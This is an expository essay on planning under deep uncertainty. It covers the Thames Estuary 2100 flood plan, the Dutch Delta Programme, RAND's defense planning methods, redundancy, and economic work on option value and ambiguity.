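The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates its Thames Estuary plan every ten. Its monitoring report for the first full update, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), found that the sea at Southend had risen by about 1.4 millimeters a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimeters a year since 1990. The agency adopted the highest scenario in the UK's 2018 climate projections, a rise of 1.15 meters between 1990 and 2100, which would require an average rise of about 13 millimeters a year after 2018. Measurements could not confirm or rule out such a rise, so the plan's new dates depended heavily on projections.

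Only the dates in the plan changed, not the heights. The largest change was for the walls upstream, which the agency now has to raise by 2050 instead of 2065. Brand and Haigh explain in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* that this change followed a new simulation of closures, which accounted for storm surges, forecasting errors, natural tidal cycles and updated climate data. Peaks in the tidal cycles can increase closures years before sea-level rise alone would. A review for London's mayor found that only 9 of the 126 kilometers of defenses west of the barrier were high enough to last beyond 2050.

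Other changes had little to do with the sea. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency moved the deadline for choosing the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040 to allow more time for planning and approval, but kept 2070 as the date for having it in operation. It also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The original plan had favored two barrier options, but a new economic analysis found that the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer, so the agency kept all of them under consideration.

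This record supports the method in one respect, because the agency changed its dates decades before any wall was too low and did not have to abandon anything it had built. But the review also found that the agency had allowed too little time for its own procedures, a problem that tide gauges could not have detected.

### Is the Thames trigger already too late?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it was closing more often than expected. The Greenwich Wire (2026), relaying the report, says a new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion. The agency replied that it was "actively assessing options", including upgrading or replacing the barrier.

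If construction takes 30 years, a decision in 2040 is just in time for a barrier needed by 2070. A barrier needed by 2060 would require a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 would have required a decision in 2020. According to the same report, closures are expected to reach 50 a year by 2035, which is 15 years before the deadline for raising the walls to reduce the number of closures.

These dates are uncertain. The agency has used the barrier to reduce river floods in west London as well as to keep out the sea, but it plans to phase out the river use by 2035, which would reduce closures. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* quotes Ivan Haigh, who helped develop the closure simulation, as fairly confident that the barrier can last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency does this, improves its forecasts and at some point raises the walls. But Hannah Cloke, a hydrologist, criticizes a "wait-and-see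 attitude" and points out that the existing barrier took 31 years to complete after the 1953 flood. The agency answers that its plan covers a range of climates and that it will reappraise the options before a review in 2030.

Cloke's criticism is hard to dismiss for a project this slow. Waiting for better information about the sea helps only if the agency can act on it in time, and a 30-year lead time uses up most of the warning that monitoring could provide. The agency could shorten the lead time by designing the barrier and getting permission for it before deciding whether to build it. That would cost money early, but far less than £20 billion.

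### False alarms and slow alarms

The number of closures is a poor signpost on its own because it varies so much from year to year. From the barrier's opening until mid-2020, only three years had more than ten closures, and one of those, mid-2013 to mid-2014, had 50. A trigger based on a single year's count would have gone off that year, even though the average over the ten years to 2020 was at most 14. The agency found no statistically significant increase in closures over the whole period.

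Averaging over several years prevents such false alarms but also delays real ones. Suppose closures jumped from 5 a year to 60 and stayed there. A ten-year average would not pass 50 until the ninth year. A three-year average would pass it in the third, but a few stormy winters could also set it off more easily. Bloemen and colleagues list detecting tipping points in time, despite large natural variability, as one of the main unsolved problems of the approach.

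Planners can reduce the problem by also monitoring a steadier indicator. Average sea level varies less than the number of storms, and the Southend record shows an acceleration that the closure record does not. The agency's ten indicators also include river flows, the condition of the walls and the number of people at risk. The agency uses simulations to estimate future closures instead of waiting for the average to rise, but this makes its decisions depend to some extent on a model again. The simulations assume, for instance, that by 2040 the agency can forecast every high tide to within 20 centimeters. If it cannot, it will close the barrier more often as a precaution and may have to raise the walls sooner.

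### Who pays for keeping options open

The agency needs rights to land for every barrier option until it chooses one. It has marked 4 square kilometers at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend within which a new barrier might go, and the flood storage option would need four marshes. Demand for land along the estuary is very high. An owner there may have to wait until 2040 to learn whether London needs the site, and most of the land the agency secures may never hold a barrier. Whether keeping all the options open is worthwhile depends on how much the agency expects to learn before it chooses.

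To preserve the existing barrier, the agency will stop closing it for smaller river floods. This will help make the barrier more reliable for the rest of London, but it will raise the flood risk in parts of west London. The agency says it will work with communities there on other protection.

Reserves of this kind are hard to justify in a public budget. Bloemen and colleagues report that the agency wanted its national flood program to return close to £8 in benefits for every £1 spent. A wall that a town needs today can meet that standard more easily than land that a city may need in 2070. Cost estimates have also grown. Upgrading or replacing the barrier was originally estimated to cost between £1.6 billion and £5.3 billion. The engineering institution IET put the whole updated plan at £16 billion, and a new barrier alone is now reported to cost more than that.

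Meanwhile, some choices become harder to reverse. The number of homes in the plan's area rose by 17 percent between 2009 and the 2021 review. Each new home adds to the damage a flood could do, which strengthens the case for higher walls and makes retreat less realistic, a problem planners call lock-in. Bloemen and colleagues cite critics who argue that pathway studies encourage lock-in by focusing on small steps and the immediate causes of risk while neglecting larger changes in how people live and who makes decisions. The agency tries to limit lock-in by asking councils to plan their riversides together with future flood walls, and it has objected to ground-floor homes near the barrier.

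The agency also depends on other people to carry out the plan. It maintains only 12 percent of the estuary's fixed defenses, or 39 percent by length. Under an 1879 law it can repair neglected defenses in London and charge the owners, but outside that area it has no express power to force owners to make repairs.

### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands uses pathways on a larger scale. Its Delta Programme covers flood protection and freshwater supply for the whole country, and brings together national ministries, provinces, cities and regional water authorities. Bloemen and colleagues compare it with the Thames plan. They include people with central roles in both programs, so they are not neutral, but they also drew on surveys, interviews and a formal evaluation of the law behind the Delta Programme.

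They found that pathways helped both countries get a long-term plan approved. Politicians who could not agree on how fast the sea would rise could still agree on the next step, and the maps gave them a reason to support keeping later options open. Carrying out the plans was harder. Local authorities and companies may lose interest when the national government replaces a fixed blueprint with an adaptive plan. Instead of a list of what to build and by when, a council may get an instruction to keep a strip of land empty in case someone needs it.

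An agency can also keep monitoring and never act. Reaching a trigger gives officials a reason to act, but somebody still has to approve the work and pay for it, just as the US government still has to issue each new set of rules for the Colorado River. The Dutch address this partly through a law that gives their program its own commissioner and a dedicated fund, so planners do not have to start looking for money when they reach a trigger. London's plan has a timetable of reviews but no comparable fund.

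The Dutch government reassesses the program's main strategies every six years. The first reassessment, in 2020, kept the overall course with some adjustments, and the second was due in 2026. The first full review of the Thames plan also kept the general direction, though it changed dates and reopened options. This could mean that both plans were well designed, or that the people running established programs rarely conclude that they need a different strategy. Neither country has yet faced the hardest test, switching to a very different and much more expensive pathway.

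### Do adaptive plans do better than fixed ones?

Nobody can compare the results of London's adaptive plan with those of a fixed plan, because London can follow only one. Researchers can make such comparisons in simulations, but they have usually tested their own methods on their own problems. Zanutto, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Battle of the Water Futures*, say that nobody has systematically compared the robust, flexible and adaptive approaches to planning water networks. Even when researchers used the same network, they made different assumptions about its future.

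In the Battle of the Water Futures, a competition meant to provide a common test, teams plan 75 years of drinking water supply for an invented country based on the Netherlands. They decide where to lay pipes, when to open new water sources and how to set policy. The organizers judge the plans on finances, greenhouse gas emissions, reliability and fairness, but do not reveal how they will combine these into a ranking, so teams must find their own compromise, as real planners do.

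The competition has three rounds of 25 years each. Teams receive expert scenarios for factors such as population, with a warning that the real values may fall outside the range. They submit a plan, and the organizers simulate the first round. After seeing the results of each round, teams may revise the plan or start again. Lead times are also uncertain, so a desalination plant expected to take 5 years may take 10.

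The organizers published these rules in November 2025 and promised a separate report on the teams' solutions and outcomes. Every team can revise its plan, so the results may not show how much adapting helps. Measuring that would require running each team's first plan unchanged through all 75 years and comparing the results. The simulated water companies also carry out every plan exactly as written, so the competition doesn't test whether a team could persuade a finance ministry to pay for a pipe that the country may not need for 30 years.

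## Why do defense planners pay for broad capacity and redundancy?

Governments routinely buy warships and train reserve units that may never fight, even when they hesitate to pay for a spare water pipe. Armies take years to build, so a government cannot wait for a war before it begins building one, and enemies look for whatever it failed to prepare for. RAND developed two planning methods for the US military to deal with this problem. In one, planners test an existing plan by looking for what would make it fail. The other helps them decide which forces to buy when they do not know whom they will fight.

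### Finding what a plan depends on

During the Cold War, US Army planners could extend current trends into the future and prepare for one main enemy. This became hard to defend when the Soviet bloc collapsed. While helping the Army plan its doctrine for up to 30 years ahead, RAND worked out a method that starts with the plan instead of a forecast. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps:

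1. List the important assumptions behind the plan.
2. Find the ones that could fail in the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts that would show an assumption becoming weaker.
4. Define shaping actions, which usually make an assumption less likely to fail.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case it fails anyway.

An assumption is "important" here only if finding it false would force the organization to change its plan significantly. The Army assumed it would fight alongside other countries' forces and spent heavily preparing to do so, but this assumption was not important because the Army could have fought alone in much the same way. An important assumption was that American long-range weapons would be effective, because the Army's whole concept of operations relied on them.

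The team found 23 assumptions by reading the Army's draft doctrine and questioning its writers. Fifteen were explicit and eight were implicit. In the sample the team published, only the implicit ones were arguably important.

To learn what might change, the team asked 16 officers and analysts to imagine that they had slept for 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world, and then had to guess what the Army's job now was. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible, such as the United States no longer acting as the world's policeman. But all 16 worked at RAND, so the exercise could easily have left out a change that nobody there had considered.

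Some assumptions are much easier to monitor than others. If a rival tested technology that could defeat precision-guided or stealth weapons, the Army would probably hear of it, and could estimate how soon the rival would have it in service. It would be harder to tell whether the United Nations was taking over as the world's main peacekeeper, because it might intervene in one conflict but not the next. Sometimes an assumption fails without warning, as when anti-tank weapons proved unexpectedly effective in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War.

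As on the Thames, planners can safely wait only if the warning will leave them enough time to act, or if they can act quickly after the assumption fails.

### Preparing for a change or preventing it

Hedging and shaping actions can address the same worry in very different ways. The Army could hedge against the failure of its long-range weapons by training some units to fight without them, but the weapons would be just as likely to fail. As a shaping action, Dewar and colleagues recommend researching how an enemy might counter the weapons and how to defeat those countermeasures, which would make failure less likely.

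Hedging requires more imagination, because planners must work out what they would do if the assumption had already failed. At an Army workshop, participants imagined that the United Nations had started using regional armies for peacekeeping and no longer needed American soldiers. They redesigned the US Army with a small overseas combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for training and emergencies at home, and a group of full-time soldiers to train the reserves. The hedging actions are the parts of such a redesign that the Army would have to begin before knowing whether it needed them.

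Shaping often involves influencing other people. Dewar and colleagues' examples include a military service lobbying Congress for the budget its plans assume, and the United States opening diplomatic relations with Latvia to help break up the Soviet Union. *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book by Dewar, describes shaping actions as intended "to control the future as much as possible". A service worried about its budget could instead hedge by deciding in advance which units to cut. Both responses address the same uncertainty, but lobbying works by changing the minds of the people who are supposed to control the service, so shaping raises the question of power more directly than hedging does.

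Hedging can also mean holding off on acquisitions. In the late 1970s, when oil prices were high, other companies were buying rivals to get their oil fields. Shell's planners thought prices might collapse, so the company avoided paying a premium for fields or firms. When prices fell, it bought reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier.

A badly handled hedge can also undermine a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues give the example of someone facing a wild animal. Standing still and looking fierce may prevent an attack, while backing away to get a head start may provoke one. Similarly, an army that openly prepares to evacuate an ally's capital may encourage the invasion it hopes to deter. Dewar and colleagues suggest that planners sometimes hedge in secret or wait until shaping is clearly failing. However, legislators and the public cannot judge secret preparations.

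Dewar and colleagues accept that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, so they judge their own method by whether planners find it useful. They report that parts of the Army did. This is weak evidence, because planners can find a method useful without making better decisions.

### Forces for many kinds of mission

For about four decades, American planners decided what forces to buy by preparing for one or two very demanding wars. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, the RAND analyst Paul K. Davis calls this a trick that worked because of the particular enemy. The Soviet Union was a threat worldwide, on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so forces designed to fight it were useful for much else. In the 1990s planners replaced the Soviet threat with two regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea,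 which covered a much narrower range of threats.

The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) announced a change to "capabilities-based" planning. The department argued that it could not know which country or group would threaten American interests decades later, but could anticipate the weapons and tactics an enemy might use. Planners would therefore focus more on how an enemy might fight than on who it would be. Davis defines the approach as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities for a wide range of challenges, "while working within an economic framework".

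For example, planners might want the ability to stop an armored invasion within 100 kilometers, wherever it happens. Davis describes simulations that varied the attacker's speed and size, the number of American aircraft and missiles in place on the first day, how many vehicles each could destroy, and how long enemy air defenses kept them away. In one combination that met the goal, the United States had the equivalent of 100 F-16 fighters ready at the start, got past the air defenses within a day and destroyed at least four vehicles per aircraft per day. The attackers advanced only 35 kilometers a day and stopped after losing 1,000 vehicles. Results were poor when the attackers moved much faster or their air defenses lasted longer.

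As in robust decision making, planners learn which conditions would make a force fail, rather than whether it would win one particular war. They can then pay for modules, such as a headquarters staff or a type of bomb, that commanders can combine for different missions.

### Can it justify any purchase?

A planner who imagines enough missions can find a use for almost any weapon. *Bad Idea*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a critic who says the approach helps justify big, expensive programs. USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) argues that planners should go back to identifying likely enemies and design a strategy for each, based on that enemy's politics and economy as well as its weapons.

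Dewar and colleagues had met a version of this problem in the Army. They tried to analyze a ranked list of equipment the Army would want regardless of cost. The list covered almost anything that might happen, so they could not tell what it assumed about the future. It reflected a view of what would matter only after the Army had cut it to fit a budget.

Davis's answer to the criticism is also the budget. He explicitly rejects a "blank-check policy" of preparing for anything conceivable. To show how planners might choose, he gives invented scores out of ten for several purchases, on a scale where the existing force scores 5. Dividing each improvement by its cost gives the last column:

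| Purchase | Cost, $ billions | Score | Points gained per $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bombs | 0.05 | 6.2 | 24 |
| Permanent joint headquarters | 0.25 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Support for independent brigades | 0.30 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Extra squadron of F-22 fighters | 0.60 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Large command and surveillance package | 2.00 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

The fighters improve the force as much as the small bombs do but cost 12 times as much. For the price of the squadron, the department could buy all of the first three items. A planner with no budget limit would buy everything in the table.

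However, the scores are weighted averages of performance in two classes of conflict and the effects on managing the force and on allies and enemies, and somebody has to choose the weights. If only the second class of conflict mattered, the small bombs would add nothing and support for the brigades would give the best value. Davis accepts that such choices need the judgment of senior officials. RAND's *Improving Strategic Planning at the Department of Defense* describes the aim as a mix that may not be the best for any single objective but works across as many possibilities as the budget allows.

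A budget limits planners only if someone else enforces it. Davis observes that defense budgets rise and fall with a broad sense of how threatened the country is. In his foreword to the 2001 review, written just after the September 11 attacks, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wrote that "this nation can afford to spend what is needed". In a later paper, *Rethinking Defense Planning* (2007), Davis asks planners for "stewardship and humility", which is good advice but harder to enforce than a spending limit.

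Naming an enemy does not prevent inflated spending either. Davis reports that planners in the 1990s assumed larger Iraqi and North Korean forces than seemed likely to exist. CSIS adds that both approaches examine threats and differ mainly in how many. It also points out that the two standard scenarios were poor forecasts. The United States invaded Iraq instead of defending against it, then fought a long war against insurgents, and North Korea had not invaded the South. This is a good argument for considering more kinds of war, but it does not show that the 2001 review led to the right purchases. The review emphasized space, information operations and reaching distant theaters, which are not the main things an army needs to occupy a hostile country.

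Forces that planners buy as a hedge can also influence what other countries do. The Department of Defense wanted a broad range of capabilities "to hedge against and dissuade future threats". A large navy prepares a country for war at sea, and may also persuade a rival that competing would be too expensive. Davis makes a similar point about military research. But the rival could instead decide that it needs a larger navy too. Either way, the country has changed the conditions it was preparing for, even if its planners only meant to be ready.

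### The return to named enemies

Planners have since gone back to planning against specific opponents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* described an early stage of this shift as a "more or less explicit abandonment" of Rumsfeld's policy. According to *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario* (Lee, 2025), US planning has recently concentrated on a single case, a large Chinese invasion of Taiwan that American forces must halt quickly. Australia's 2024 National Defence Strategy similarly replaced a "balanced force" for many contingencies with a "focused force" for the country's most serious risks.

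Supporters of planning around a Chinese invasion of Taiwan call it the worst case. Their reasoning resembles the Cold War method and works only if forces that can handle an invasion can also handle the alternatives. If China instead blockaded the island for a year, a force designed to sink an invasion fleet in a few weeks could run short of ammunition, escorts or cargo ships. Concentrating on one scenario makes sense if it is much more likely or more harmful than the others, but planners need some evidence that it is.

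### What is a spare unit worth?

Planners can also buy several units that do the same job, so the job still gets done if one fails. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended this practice in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* against reformers who generally treated overlapping government agencies as waste. He argued that governments, like engineers, can build reliable systems by duplicating unreliable parts. He saw the separation of powers and the division of authority between states and the federal government as redundancy of this kind.

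Suppose an army headquarters has two radio links, each out of order 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, both are out 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. A third link would reduce this to 0.1 percent. Each extra link costs about the same and makes total failure ten times less likely, which is a good bargain.

Landau recognized that this depends on independence. Suppose that 2 percent of the time the enemy jams every radio at once. If c is the chance of the shared cause and p is each link's own chance of failure, the chance of losing all n links is:

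c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

| Number of radio links | All fail, no shared cause | All fail, 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

The second link is still well worth having, but the third helps much less and the fourth hardly at all. No number of radios can bring the figure below 2 percent.

A different kind of backup can help more than a third radio, even if it is less reliable. Suppose the headquarters has two radios and adds a motorcycle courier who fails to get through 30 percent of the time, for reasons unrelated to the radios or the jamming. The chance of losing all contact is then 0.3 × 3.0 percent, or about 0.9 percent, less than half the chance with a third radio. The United States keeps nuclear weapons on submarines, bombers and land-based missiles partly because an enemy would find it hard to disable all of them in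 the same way.

Under deep uncertainty, planners rarely know the chance that a single cause, such as jamming, will disable all their radios at once. If that chance were 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent, a third radio would reduce the risk of losing contact from about 1.1 to 0.2 percent and would probably be worth buying. Years without jamming would not show that the chance is low, because an enemy may save jamming for a war.

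Planners who use assumption-based planning can also overlook shared causes of failure. If a plan's assumptions could fail in ten ways, there are 1,023 combinations of failures. Dewar and colleagues therefore advise planners to study each failure separately, unless a particular combination clearly needs attention. Losing satellites that both guide weapons and carry messages would cause one such combination, but planners would first have to notice that both functions depend on the same satellites.

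### When backups make things worse

People can make redundancy less effective than calculated, or even harmful. After the September 11 attacks, many people wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards might make the sites less secure.

One danger of redundancy is that the backup itself can cause the disaster. Each new guard, for example, is another person who could help a thief. If each guard has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being disloyal, a team of 10 has about a 1 percent chance of including a traitor, and a team of 100 has almost a 10 percent chance. Screening helps, but trusted insiders are dangerous because they have already passed it. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984.

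Sagan also expected people to work less carefully when they know that others are doing the same job. In 2007 a US Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without realizing it, after several people had failed to make the required checks. Each check was supposed to be an independent chance to catch the mistake, but each person could assume that someone else had looked.

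Finally, people may take bigger risks because they trust the backup. A commander with three radios might move farther from friendly troops than a commander with one, and so be in more danger if the enemy jams them all. Sagan argued that governments should estimate how people will react to an extra layer before counting it as protection, not that they should avoid redundancy. Even purely mechanical backups can have side effects, as with Ben-Haim's nuclear safety devices.

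### Robust to the expected, fragile to the rest

Careful preparation for known dangers can leave a system more exposed to unfamiliar ones. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle explained how in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), using a simple model of a forest. Sparks land more often in some places than in others, and fire spreads to every connected tree. To save as much timber as possible, the forest's designer leaves gaps between the trees as firebreaks, mostly where sparks are common.

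The design produces a lot of timber and keeps most fires small. But it leaves large unbroken areas where sparks are rare, so an unusual spark can start an enormous fire. If the pattern of sparks changes, the forest may do far worse than it has in the past. Carlson and Doyle describe such systems as "robust, yet fragile". In a 2002 paper, *Complexity and Robustness*, they give the example of the Boeing 777, which copes well with turbulence and uneven loads but could be disabled by tiny faults in a few computer chips.

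An army that prepares mainly for one invasion takes a similar risk. Planning for more kinds of mission reduces the risk, but planners still choose defenses according to the dangers they have listed. In the model, the fragility comes from using limited resources to get the best average result for one pattern of sparks, so it does not follow that every form of protection creates an equal weakness somewhere else.

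In *Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion* (2002), Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer changed the forest model so that the designer gave extra weight to very large losses. Disastrous fires became far rarer, but the average yield fell somewhat. Defense planners can apply the same principle by keeping some general-purpose forces that their main scenario does not require. However, the forest designer knows how likely a spark is in each place. Planners don't have such probabilities for the threats they face, so they cannot calculate how many extra forces to keep in the same way.

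## Does deep uncertainty always favor keeping options open?

A general-purpose military force, a wall that the town can raise later, and land set aside for a future Thames barrier all cost money now but let people choose later, after learning more. The value of being able to do this is called option value. Economists worked out long ago when a planner who knows the odds should pay for it. When nobody knows the odds, the answer depends on the decision rule, and under some of the most cautious rules the planner gives up options early.

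### Why learning makes flexibility valuable

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when development can be postponed but not undone. A planner who expects to learn more about the land's value should be slower to develop it than one who ignores the possibility of learning more, even if both are risk-neutral. The economist Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year and called this the irreversibility effect.

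Suppose the coastal town owns a marsh that a developer would buy for $6 million today or $5 million next year. With equal odds, the marsh is worth either $10 million as flood storage or nothing, and a study due next year will show which. Its average value as flood storage is only $5 million, so a council that ignored the study would sell today. If the council waits, it can keep the marsh if it proves useful and sell it if not:

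0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = $7.5 million

Economists measure this benefit in two ways. One is how much learning is worth to someone who has already decided to preserve the land. Without the study, holding the marsh for a year would be worth $5 million, so the study adds $2.5 million. The other is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is $1.5 million here. This second measure is more common in work on investment. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two are related.

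According to the OECD, this kind of value requires uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a chance to learn more. The step may be the spending itself. A fishing fleet, for example, has few other uses, so its owners cannot easily get their money back.

In 1979 the economist David Kreps extended the idea to menus of any kind. A diner booking a table for tomorrow may prefer a restaurant that serves fish and steak to one that serves only fish or only steak, because she doesn't know which she will want. Kreps assumed that a longer menu is never worse. He also assumed that if adding a dish does not improve a menu, it still does not improve it after other dishes join the list. He proved that such a person acts as if she valued a menu M by this formula:

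V(M) = sum over s of the largest U(x, s) for any x in M

Here s is the tastes she might turn out to have, and U(x, s) is how good dish x would be if she had them. Preferring flexibility is therefore equivalent to expecting to learn something, even if only about oneself.

In 1984, Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy defined a position as more flexible if people can move from it to more other positions at a given cost. They showed that, under certain conditions, people should choose more flexible positions the more they expect new information to change their beliefs.

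The value of keeping options open depends on what one learns by waiting. In a simple example with two possible futures, project A pays 10 in the first and nothing in the second, project B does the reverse, and waiting to choose between them costs 2.

| Choice | First future | Second future | Average at equal odds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A now | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Project B now | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
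| Wait, learn which pays | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Wait, learn nothing, choose A | 8 | −2 | 3 | 12 |

If waiting reveals which project will succeed, it is better than committing now under all three rules. Waiting has an average result of 8 compared with 5, a worst result of 8 compared with 0, and a largest regret of 2 compared with 10. Committing now is better under all three rules if waiting reveals nothing. The planner is equally uncertain in both cases, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify keeping options open. Adaptive pathways therefore need signposts that show planners when to change course, as well as alternative routes.

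The rules differ in how much a planner would pay to learn which future will occur. At equal odds, a planner who maximizes the average would pay up to 5, while one who uses the worst-case or minimax regret rule would pay up to 10, the whole value of the better project. If the planner can instead put half the money into each project and earn 5 in either future, they would pay at most 5 under any of the three rules. Splitting the money gives some of the protection of waiting, even though the planner learns nothing.

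Real studies can also be wrong. If a planner knows that a study identifies the right project four times in five, following it earns an average of 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 in either future, and waiting is still best. But if nobody knows how often the study is wrong, following it could earn −2, which is a regret of 12. A planner using the worst-case or minimax regret rule would then ignore the study and commit at once. Deep uncertainty about how reliable the information is can therefore cancel the benefit of waiting for it.

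### When waiting is the gamble

Now suppose a buyer offers the town $5 million for an old ferry terminal. The offer expires today, and a later sale would bring between $2 million and $12 million. Under the worst-case rule, the town sells, because $5 million is more than the $2 million it might get later. Under minimax regret, it waits, because its largest possible regret is $7 million if it sells and the price would have reached $12 million, but only $3 million if it waits and gets $2 million.

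Under the worst-case rule, an option's value depends only on what it adds in the worst future. A fire escape is useful in that future, but a chance to gain from a high price is useful only in better futures, which don't affect the choice. So the rule can favor keeping options that limit a loss and giving up options that might bring a gain. Even a protective option may cost too much in the worst future, as the raisable wall did.

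Minimax regret gives more weight to opportunities because it counts a missed gain as a loss, but it does not always favor waiting. If the terminal could fetch at most $7 million later, the largest regret would be $2 million for selling now and $3 million for waiting, so the town would sell.

### Unknown odds and ordinary risk

Economists have studied these choices mostly with Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which assumes the least favorable probabilities in a set. In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002; journal version 2007), Nishimura and Ozaki compare unknown odds with an increase in ordinary risk, where outcomes vary more but people know the probabilities. Both make a firm more likely to wait before investing. Their 2004 companion paper on job search found that unknown odds make a worker stop searching sooner.

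A simple version of the job search shows why. A worker has an offer for a one-year job and can look for one more offer at a cost of $5,000. The second offer is equally likely to be $40,000 or $80,000, and the worker can still take the first if the second is worse. Searching is worthwhile if half the gap between $80,000 and the first offer exceeds $5,000, so the worker accepts any first offer above $70,000.

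If the possible offers are further apart, at $30,000 and $90,000, the worker holds out for at least $80,000. The better offer is more attractive, and the worse one does no harm because the worker can refuse it. But if the offers stay at $40,000 and $80,000 and the chance of the better one could be anything from 25 to 75 percent, a cautious worker plans for 25 percent and accepts anything above $60,000.

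For investment, Nishimura and Ozaki imagine a firm that owns a patent and must decide when to build a factory to use it. Suppose the factory costs $100 million and would earn $25 million this year. Next year it would earn $180 million in a boom or $60 million in a slump. A firm that waits gives up this year's $25 million, but it can then build if there is a boom, making $80 million, and not build if there is a slump. The table leaves out interest and gives amounts in millions of dollars.

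| Situation | Value of building now | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds of boom and slump | 45 | 40 | Build |
| Equal odds, but profits of 200 or 40 | 45 | 50 | Wait |
| Chance of a boom between 25 and 75 percent | 15 | 20 | Wait |

Both kinds of uncertainty make the firm wait, but for different reasons. More risk makes the patent more valuable because the firm can take the larger profit and avoid the larger loss. The value of the firm's best choice rises from $45 million to $50 million. Unknown odds reduce that value to $20 million, and the firm waits only because they reduce the value of building even more.

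The full model gives the same pattern for a firm whose profit changes continually. Let ρ be the discount rate, μ the expected growth of profit and σ its volatility. A factory that now earns π a year is worth:

π / (ρ − μ) if the firm trusts its estimate of growth

π / (ρ − μ + κσ) if it fears that growth could be lower by as much as κσ

The number κ measures how little the firm trusts its estimate. With a discount rate of 10 percent, growth of 2 percent and volatility of 20 percent, the formulas imply that the firm should build a $100 million factory once profit reaches about $14.5 million a year. That threshold rises to $18.1 million if volatility is 30 percent, and to $15.6 million if volatility stays at 20 percent but growth could be anywhere from 0 to 4 percent. When profit is $10 million a year, the unused patent is worth about $35 million in the first case, $44 million with higher volatility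 and $16 million with unknown growth.

The worker and the firm react differently because accepting a job ends the worker's uncertainty, while building a factory begins the firm's. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang 2004; journal version 2011) puts both results into one general model and shows that unknown odds always make an option less valuable to a planner who uses this rule. The planner acts sooner if acting ends the uncertainty, but may act later if the results of acting are also uncertain, depending on whether the unknown odds reduce the value of acting more than the value of waiting.

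Their main example is a project that costs 145 and is worth 100 at first. Its value rises or falls by half in each of two periods, and the investor values money one period away at a fifth of its face value. After one rise the project is worth 150, so investing then brings a profit of 5. After a second rise it would be worth 225, for a profit of 80. If a rise and a fall are known to be equally likely, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 8, so the investor waits. If the chance of another rise could be as low as a quarter, waiting is worth 4, so the investor takes the 5.

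Miao and Wang find the same pattern when a firm decides whether to close. Not knowing the odds for its own business makes a firm close sooner if it knows what it could earn elsewhere, but a firm that is unsure about the alternative may keep going.

They also show that greater ignorance can reduce the value of waiting for a better opportunity. An investor gives weight 1 − ε to a best estimate and allows any distribution for the remaining ε. The value of waiting is proportional to 1 − ε, so it falls to zero when the investor knows nothing (ε = 1). That investor should take any project that is profitable in the worst case. Under this rule, more uncertainty therefore does not always call for more flexibility.

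Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Risk, ambiguity, and the exercise of employee stock options*, Izhakian and Yermack (2017) studied when executives exercise stock options, which let them buy company shares at a fixed price. Executives tended to exercise their options later when the share price was more volatile and earlier when the odds were less clear (greater ambiguity). Volatility had about 2.5 times as much influence as ambiguity. An executive who buys the shares and sells them immediately ends the uncertainty, so this resembles the job search. The study estimates ambiguity statistically, and other differences between companies could explain part of the association.

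### Why free information can look harmful

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with precise probabilities who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Evidence is free if getting it takes no money, time or effort and doesn't change the options or the value of their outcomes. Being told how a detective novel ends is not free, because it spoils the book.

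*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns, one holding ten black marbles and the other ten white ones. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1, so its expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. A person who learns which urn was selected before betting can bet only if it is the black one, and so expect 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.

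The theorem holds because an informed person can choose the best option for each possible piece of evidence, while an uninformed person must choose one option for all of them. The informed person's average result is never lower, because they could still choose that same option whatever the evidence.

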